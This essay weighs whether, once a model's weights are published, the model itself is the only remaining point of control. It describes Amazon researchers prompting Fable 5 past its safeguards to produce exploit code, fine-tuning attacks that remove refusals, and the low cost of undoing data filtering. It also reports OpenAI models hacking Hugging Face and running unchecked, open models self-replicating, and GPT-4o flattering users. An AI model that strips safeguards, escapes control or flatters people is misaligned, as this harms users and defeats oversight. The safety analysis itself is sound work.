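# Open-Weight Release and the Claim That Only the Model Is Left to Control

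## Models, deployment contexts and published weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer can no longer choose the users, block their requests or take the model back. Some researchers and policymakers conclude that the model's properties are the only thing left to control. Others reply that hosting sites, cloud providers, payment firms, software defenders and the courts can still strongly influence how much harm follows.

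### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A program turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. In training, the developer runs the same calculation over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. The program is short and much the same from one model to the next, so most of what a developer has paid for is in the weights.

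Running a finished model means loading its weights into the memory of specialised processors, which is expensive for a large model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when the paper was written. The paper puts the minimum at eight H100s, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. Running the model at its original precision, with room for very long documents, takes twelve.

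Some newer models are far larger. The launch post on the Kimi site describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, those would fill the memory of about 38 H100s. A small imitation of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer. People who cannot buy the hardware can often rent it by the hour. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access because a developer can release a model to everyone and still leave many people unable to run it.

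Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and a publisher might use text in a language that the original developer neglected. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight times what the weights need at one byte each, but other methods need less. One of them, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The fine-tuned model is called a derivative, and its maker often publishes it too.

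Developers also use this kind of further training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A trained refusal is a model-level safeguard, meaning a protection contained in the weights and therefore in every copy of them. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove it with more training.

### Hosted access, open weights and open source

Most users of AI never handle model weights. They have hosted access, which means the model stays on a provider's computers and they reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API). An API lets another company's software send text to the model and receive the reply. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their main models, Claude and GPT, only through hosted access.

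A developer makes an open-weight release by putting the model's files on a public site such as Hugging Face. Some people then run the model on their own hardware or on rented cloud machines, and others pay a company to run it for them, which Solaiman and colleagues call managed hosting. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, for example, is available both through the company's cloud service Bedrock and as a download from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A person can therefore have hosted access to an open-weight model, and the host need not be the developer. Hosting sites and cloud providers are intermediaries between developer and user, and they can permit or refuse use.

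*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Deleting the files from Hugging Face would stop new downloads there but would not affect the copies that people already have.

Journalists and developers often call these models "open source". Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* describes the term as imprecise shorthand, because the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term for releases that include both, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, and treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere in the middle, because much but not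 all of their data is published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and finds that none provides the account of its training data that the definition requires.

The difference matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model or trace a flaw to its origin, but much less for control, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

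### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026, had the highest score of any open-weight model at the start of December. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, scored highest among the American ones. Both rankings come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts old and new models on one scale. Other prominent open-weight models are Z.AI's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

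All of them trail the best closed models by months. Raschka measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score and the day the weights of the open model with that score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and Ergo was 175. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so these figures show no steady narrowing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reports a similar lag of two to five months from a Hugging Face survey that also counted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen. The British government estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber skills alone.

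These lags are much shorter on some tests than on others. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it uses private questions or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Amazon (2026) published results with the same pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.2. On Amazon's own unpublished software tasks, they scored 58.6 and 85.3. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, though Artificial Analysis also removed some of the easier questions, which could account for part of the wider gap in its index. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

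### What surrounds a running model

A model's deployment context is everything around the running model that affects what it does in the world. Tse and colleagues call this the "deployment environment" and include the field of use, operating settings, regulations, kinds of users, infrastructure and available oversight. They note that changes in these can considerably alter a model's risks even when its capabilities stay the same.

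With hosted access, the provider sets much of the context. It designs the interface, including any hidden instructions placed before the user's words. It decides whom to admit, perhaps after an identity check, and whom to ban. It can run filters, which are separate programs that read requests and replies and block some of them, and it can keep logs and search them for abuse. When it learns of a problem, it can update the model for every user at once or withdraw it. Filters, identity checks, logs and bans are system-level safeguards because the provider runs them separately from the model's weights.

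The deployment context also includes tools. The software that connects a model to files, websites or a command line, often called a harness, turns a chatbot into an agent that can act. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face made a related point to Hall about an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment.

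The provider never controlled other parts of the context. Legislatures and courts make the law that applies to a user. Banks run their own fraud checks, software makers patch their own products, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen the orders they receive. Would-be attackers bring their own skill, money and equipment. Tse and colleagues sort those who might misuse a model into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. The tiers interact because a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

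A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls the interface, user access, filters or logs for copies that other people run. Laws and banks' fraud checks remain in place, and users still have to get any laboratory equipment they need elsewhere.

Providers do not fully control hosted models either. Tse and colleagues concede that providers can see little of what customers do with the output, and that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through fine-tuning services that the provider sells.

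### One tutoring model offered in three ways

Suppose a company trains a model to help thirteen-year-olds with mathematics and science. It could sell the model to schools as a finished app, offer it through an API to firms that build their own homework products, or publish the weights, which are the same in all three cases.

| Part of the context | School app | API | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and hidden instructions | The company | The homework firm | Whoever runs the copy |
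| Admitted users | The company and the school | The company admits firms; each firm admits pupils | Whoever runs the copy |
| Tools | The company | Mostly the homework firm | Whoever runs the copy |
| Filters | The company | The company; the firm can add its own | Whoever runs the copy |
| Logs | The company, perhaps shared with teachers | The company for requests; the firm for pupils | Whoever runs the copy |
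| Updates | The company | The company | Whoever runs the copy; the company can only offer a new version |
| Withdrawal | The company | The company, for one firm or for all | Nobody, for all the copies at once |
| Laws, other firms' defences, an attacker's skill and equipment | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders |

A pupil might ask which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. In the app, the company knows the question comes from a child in a science class. It can have the model answer with a safety warning, and it can let the teacher see the exchange. Through the API, the company sees the question and the name of the homework firm, but probably nothing about the child, and it relies on the firm to check ages and write sensible instructions. If the model is running from a download, the company sees none of this.

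That last case covers very different situations. A school's own technicians might run the downloaded model on a server in the building, with class lists, filters and logs that teachers can read. Pupils would be about as well protected as in the app, with more privacy. A cloud company might host the model under its own terms of use. Somebody else might delete the tutoring instructions, fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses anything, and use it for purposes unrelated to school. The company that trained the model has no say in which of these happens and often will not find out.

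Real releases combine models, deployment contexts and published weights. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro into its apps and API in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face on November 5. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn the model for everyone, but now it can do so only for those who use its own service.

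### Safety in context, and an apparent exception

Safety engineers traditionally judge a product in its place of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs limits on its force because it handles frail people. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff approach. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly hold that safety is not a property of a language model.

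Published weights look like the exception, because the developer has no single context to examine and can't control which ones will arise. McDermid and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in car engineering, where analysing an electric motor without knowing how many a car would have, or on which wheels, proved harder than analysing an actual design. To address the problem, Tse and colleagues would assess a hosted model as its provider intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and a published model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced group could extract through fine-tuning.

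## The argument that only the model is left to control

People who say that only the model is left to control rarely set out the whole argument. It depends on claims about where harm comes from, what a developer gives up by publishing weights, and whether anyone else can step in. The numbered version here is a reconstruction from several works:

1. How much harm a model does depends on the model and on its deployment context.
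2. A provider that hosts a model sets much of that context.
3. Publishing the weights ends the developer's hold on the context.
4. Nobody else can take over the hold that the developer gave up.
5. Whatever is in the weights stays in every copy.
6. Therefore the model is the only point of control.

Tse and colleagues write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". Toh and Jain argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that publishing the weights of the most capable models "forfeits every safety lever a developer has after release". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the protections that developers of closed models rely on, including safety training, filters and usage policies, and finds that none gives "reliable assurances" for open weights.

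However, none of these authors fully accepts the conclusion. Tse and colleagues call hosting platforms and the firms that run the models "the main remaining levers" for identity checks and monitoring, which contradicts the claim that nobody else can take over. Casper and colleagues consider only technical safeguards and allow that other measures, such as identity checks and incident reporting, may also be crucial. Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not publish frontier models, and they want regulators to decide who gets access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are steps that many harmful uses require and that somebody can block or watch.

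### Three conclusions that people run together

The claim can mean that the model is the developer's last point of control. The developer cannot reach copies that others hold, so any measure it wants to apply to them must be built into the weights or taken before publication. This follows if publication ends the developer's control and the contents of the weights persist, whether or not a cloud company or a court can also act.

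A much bolder claim is that the model is the only point at which anyone can exert control. It also requires that no hosting site, cloud provider, bank, DNA synthesis company, police force or other party can step in. The claim could be true of some harms but not others. If a single bank reliably blocked a certain kind of fraud, the claim would be false for that fraud, even if nothing stopped people from using the same model to write malware.

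Context still affects harm after a developer releases a model's weights. A hospital and a fraudster can download identical files and cause very different amounts of harm with them. The argument that only the model is left to control starts from the premise that harm depends on both model and context. If context had no effect, a developer would lose nothing by giving up control of it. Some people go further than the argument and treat context as if it no longer affected harm, which contradicts that premise.

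Tse and colleagues make the same point in their method for setting risk thresholds. They consider the deployment environment, the people who might misuse the model, the model's capabilities, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable to release therefore depends partly on how well defended society is.

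The confusion can lead to practical mistakes. A government that assumes the developer's last point of control is also everyone else's might neglect the platforms and firms that could still help. An evaluator who thinks context no longer matters might treat a score on a dangerous-capability test as a forecast of casualties.

Even if the contents of the weights persist, it also doesn't follow that the model is a point of control. Every downloaded copy includes the refusals the developer trained into it, but a user may be able to train them away the same day. The technical evidence on how durable such safeguards can be is mixed so far. If they are easy to remove, the developer has little control through the model either, and its last effective decision is whether to publish the weights. Toh and Jain rely on this when they oppose publishing frontier weights.

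### The developer's levers before and after release

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can update filters, revoke access, watch usage and shut the system down before the weights become publicly available, but that afterward "none of these interventions exist". That is nearly right for copies on other people's machines, although the developer keeps a weak version of some of these interventions.

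| Lever | What a host can do | What the developer has left after release |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Write hidden instructions; label or watermark the output | Recommend settings, which users can ignore |
| User screening | Check identities; admit some people and ban others | Nothing, if anyone can download |
| Filters | Check every request and reply | Publish a filter, which users can switch off |
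| Monitoring | Keep logs and search them for abuse | Look at public derivatives and at abuse of its own hosted service |
| Rate limits | Cap how much each account can ask | Nothing; the user's hardware sets the limit |
| Patches | Change the model or its filters for everyone at once | Offer a new version, which users can decline |
| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | Close its own service and delete its own download page |

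A host can do a lot with filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the ones on Claude Fable 5, then the company's newest public model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests for harmful cybersecurity work and stop the model from answering them. Anthropic sets the classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them tends to get answers only to those requests.

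A developer can publish a classifier along with the model's weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily disable it. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing one. A published classifier helps people who don't want to misuse the model, may deter an unsophisticated attacker, and gives other companies a starting point for their own protections.

Hosting also lets a developer offer one model with different protections to different people. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Tse and colleagues note that an open download can't admit some people and exclude others. The price of hardware does exclude people who can't afford it, but regardless of whether they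 would misuse the model.

A host that controls the interface can also add watermarks or other marks of origin as the model produces text or images, which helps platforms and fact-checkers recognise AI-generated material. Somebody running a downloaded model can skip this step. A developer can try to train a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the weights.

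Rate limits mainly restrict how many requests a person can make. Someone searching for a prompt that defeats a safeguard may need thousands of attempts, and a host can slow the search or notice it. If they run the model on their own machine, they can keep searching for as long as they have the hardware and electricity.

Monitoring has drawbacks even for companies that host their own models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data so that it could study and counter attempts to get around the safeguards, and the policy caused real problems with customers. A developer has no such data for a model that people download and run themselves. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that had more than 3 million downloads a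 month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI can see how often the model is downloaded, but it cannot tell from that figure what anyone does with it.

Some indirect evidence remains. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers examine derivatives on public sites, share incident reports, and infer patterns of misuse from abuse of similar hosted models. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers know about these models because their makers published them, but have no comparable count of privately kept ones.

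Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models to show how open release affects patching. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because users who download the model decide which version to run.

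### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Withdrawal is the most drastic of these controls, and Anthropic used it in June 2026. On June 12, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide and left its other models running. By its own account, it had deployed the public model to hundreds of millions of people.

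The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

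No government could do this to Kimi K3.1 Pro now, because an order to Moonshot AI or Hugging Face would not affect the copies people already have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, writes that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch" and complains that a proposed rule effectively rewards them for lacking one by exempting them.

The shutdown also shows the limits of withdrawal. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the directive removed a product but left the same ability widely available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't easily judge how much danger the shutdown averted.

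The order was also imprecise. It concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, as did security teams who had been using the models for defence. A hospital or a foreign ministry might reasonably prefer a model that nobody can switch off. Tse and colleagues count reduced dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. Users get that benefit because nobody can cut off their access, which is also what worries the critics.

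### Why a release cannot be undone

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". That is true of the files, but access to them can be partly undone. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it. Few people can run a model with three trillion weights at home, so if every large host dropped such a model, most of its users would probably lose access, though a well-equipped group with its own copy would be barely affected.

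A developer should treat its mistakes differently when it cannot reverse a release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Any developer may therefore miss something. A host that discovers the problem later can add a filter or take the model down. Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, its developer has to rely on the wider ecosystem to respond because it cannot undo the release.

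For this reason, Tse and colleagues set a stricter standard for publishing a model than for hosting it. A capability that is tolerable behind a host's identity checks and filters may be too dangerous to publish. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. Since nobody can recall the earlier models, they remain available alongside the new ones.

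The developer also has to consider methods that do not exist yet. People can apply next year's fine-tuning techniques and agent software to weights they download today, and the result may be more capable than anything the developer tested. A company that hosts its model faces the same uncertainty, but it decides whether to allow the improvement.

All this is a reason for caution, but not a decisive one, because delaying release also delays research, private local use and defensive work that need the weights.

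### Hosts lose control too

One objection is that the argument overrates hosted access. It compares published weights with a host that knows its users and stops abuse, but real hosts often fall short of that. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would work for a wide range of forbidden tasks. Its control also failed in June, when it had to cut off all its users because it could not check their nationalities.

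Hosted models have also caused trouble without a malicious customer. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US Rep. Lieu, describes an incident in which OpenAI's most powerful models hacked Hugging Face and went unchecked on the internet for four days. They used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. OpenAI had physical control of the weights throughout.

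These failures weaken the premise that a host sets much of the context. They also mean that a developer gives up less by publishing the weights, since it loses only the protection its controls actually provided. A host that never reads its logs, for example, gives up very little monitoring when it releases the weights.

The reply does not make the two kinds of access equivalent, though. A host that learns a safeguard has failed can still make a change that covers all its users, as Anthropic did with its new classifier, whereas the developer of a published model cannot repair any copy whose owner wants to leave it alone. How much this advantage matters depends on how quickly hosts notice problems, and four days is a long time for an AI agent to go unchecked.

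### Leaked weights, hosted fine-tuning and approved downloads

Some arrangements fall between hosting and publication, and they help to show what the developer's hold really depends on.

The argument also applies to weights that leak. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, treats released and leaked weights alike because the developer cannot decommission either. A leak could be worse in one respect, because a company that expects to host its model may put much of its protection in filters, and thieves would get the weights without them. But a thief might keep the copy secret, and then far fewer people could misuse it than if the developer had put it on Hugging Face. In either case the developer cannot control a usable copy that someone else holds, so developers of closed models also have some reason to care what their weights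 contain.

Hosted fine-tuning is the reverse case, because a customer may weaken the model's refusals while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Toh and Jain cite researchers who used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. Toh and Jain argue that the provider can detect this and revoke the customer's access, which is impossible with a downloaded copy. But a provider that doesn't inspect its customers' training data or test the resulting models may never find out. Even then, it still has its filters and logs after the refusals have gone. A developer can therefore lose the model's own safeguards before it loses control of the context, or lose control of the context first.

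Downloads limited to approved users are the hardest case to classify. Tse and colleagues recommend considering them, along with staged releases, as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness at less risk. The developer screens each applicant and can bind approved users by contract, but it gives up filters, rate limits, monitoring and patches for the copies they download. One careless or dishonest recipient can pass the files to everybody else.

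Toh and Jain seem to be inconsistent about whether a developer keeps any control over a downloaded model. In their summary of the tiers, they list "monitoring and revocation where gated" for restricted releases in the middle tier, and they accept that such a release may be a download. Elsewhere they say that a developer loses every means of control over a copy once somebody downloads it. Revoking a user's permission stops that user from downloading the next version and may give the developer grounds to sue, but the model on the user's machine still works.

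Encryption may eventually give developers something close to the ability to withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting weights so that a processor can run them only after an authorised decryption step. The key holder could then refuse permission even after distributing the files. Nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier-scale model. It would also suit approved downloads better than open ones, because a model that needs its developer's permission to run is open-weight only in a loose sense.

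The premise that publication ends the developer's control is still true despite these cases if it is about copies, because the developer has no technical way to affect an ordinary copy on a machine it does not control. An open release is the extreme case because anyone can have such a copy.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a dangerous answer has reason to switch off a filter, ignore a patch and avoid any host that keeps logs. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also finds that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

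Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models are expensive and difficult to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced groups. Both observations concern how much harm follows once the developer's controls are gone, which depends partly on context, but neither restores those controls.

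Accidents are different because the user usually wants help. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives wrong doses for a common children's medicine. A host can correct the problem for everyone at once. With a published model, the developer can only announce a new version, and clinics that miss the announcement will keep using the old one. Tse and colleagues worry that because many applications depend on a few base models, a single flaw could cause failures in many places at the same time. Fine-tuning can also create new flaws. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often miss the damage.

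The claim that nobody else can take over the host's controls is much weaker for accidents. A clinic that runs its own copy has good reason to keep the filters on, read the logs and install corrections, and it may know its patients and staff better than a distant host would. In such cases, publication largely transfers the controls to people who want to use them, though some will lack the skill or money to use them well.

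Experts disagree most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if evidence emerges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly separates loss of control from open-weight models. Its entry on open-weight models mostly covers misuse, and its entry on loss of control begins with developers who use AI to automate their own safety and oversight work.

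The argument for this view is sensible. The most capable models are closed, so dangerous kinds of autonomy should appear in them first, and the incident that Lieu's office describes began at a closed laboratory. However, Z.AI has an interest in the question because it publishes open-weight models.

Critics who take the opposite view focus on the person running the model. Most research on controlling AI systems assumes an operator who takes basic precautions, such as limiting what an agent can reach and stopping it when it misbehaves. Once anyone can download a capable model, some operators will take no precautions, and no host can intervene. A rogue closed system would also have to steal or recreate its own weights before it could spread, whereas an open model's weights are already public. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that current open-weight models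 can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there.

One answer to the critics is that stronger models under proper control could help contain weaker ones that escape. This depends on closed labs keeping their lead of a few months and on defenders getting access to the labs' models in time.

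## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

The premise that every copy keeps whatever is in the weights is true only of unaltered copies. A safeguard therefore helps against misuse only if it survives attempts to remove it. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and usually measure it by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the safeguard. Casper and colleagues think that a person with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only try to make removing it too much trouble.

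### Four kinds of model-level safeguard

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its earlier learning in place. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as suppressing a capability rather than removing it. Refusals take little effort to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and got every one to comply with harmful requests while it kept most of its other abilities.

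Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. After pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge, the developer trains the model further to make it do badly on one subject. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the numbers that the model's layers calculate from text. After RMU, text on the unwanted subject produces numbers close to a random list, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes the numbers for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one. Both methods leave the model's later layers with little usable information from the targeted text.

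In data filtering, the developer deletes documents about a subject from the pretraining text before training starts, so the model never learns it. Someone who wants the capability then has to teach it to the model, which should take longer than bringing back something the model had already learned.

A developer can also train the model on all the data in a way that collects knowledge of a dangerous subject in one part of the network. It then deletes that part before publishing the weights and can keep the complete model for its own hosted service.

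### Early claims of durability

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper from August 2024, introduced a method called TAR. During training, TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and it adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack fail. According to the abstract, the safeguards lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few steps. The conclusion calls TAR the first method to withstand the paper's tests, which TAR's own developers had chosen.

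Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used several case studies to caution against relying too much on such methods. Casper and colleagues have since found the same problem across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. The comparison is rough because one step usually uses several examples, but the defences clearly do worse in outside tests.

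A defence can stop a fine-tuning attack that uses one combination of settings, such as the choice of data and the size of each adjustment, but fail against another. There are many combinations, and a researcher who tries only a few may miss the ones that break the defence. Siddiqui and colleagues add that methods like TAR often fail when a real attack differs even slightly from the simulated one.

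Making safeguards more durable has also reduced general ability. Hossain and colleagues gave a general-knowledge test to a model that TAR's developers had published. It scored about 18%, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Few users would choose such a model if they could download the version without TAR.

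Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have not improved much as of 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the figure of several hundred steps for the best unlearning methods. Tse and colleagues write that current safeguards typically fail across the full range of modifications, including fine-tuning, model merging and direct weight editing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of technical protections for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

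### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Filtering the training data has worked considerably better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

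The team began with a list of keywords that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document that contained at least two keywords counted as suspect. The strong version of the filter deleted all suspect documents, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that stage. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

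The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, although models with circuit breaking scored lower still. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no noticeable loss.

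The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This matters for a hospital or school that adapts a model for its own use and could weaken its safeguards by accident.

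Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions, each with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and use a text they had never seen. Circuit breaking prevented this and worked well combined with filtering, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Training models on false information about the subject was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised their scores on the test.

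Many models can now search the web, so a filtered model may be able to find what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply, perhaps too reassuringly, that the model would add little because a person could use the same search tool directly. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding specialist answers online. The same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still make the search harder, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

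### How much resistance is enough

Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, conceding that 300 million tokens of further training is not very much. It is about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run of this kind takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs $50. They conclude that somebody with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Filtering may be ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to reverse, because the alternatives cost almost nothing to undo.

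Data could be a much bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing. Creating the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000, and those documents are a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good dataset might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They add that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing documents are hard to get, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model on them or paste them into the prompt.

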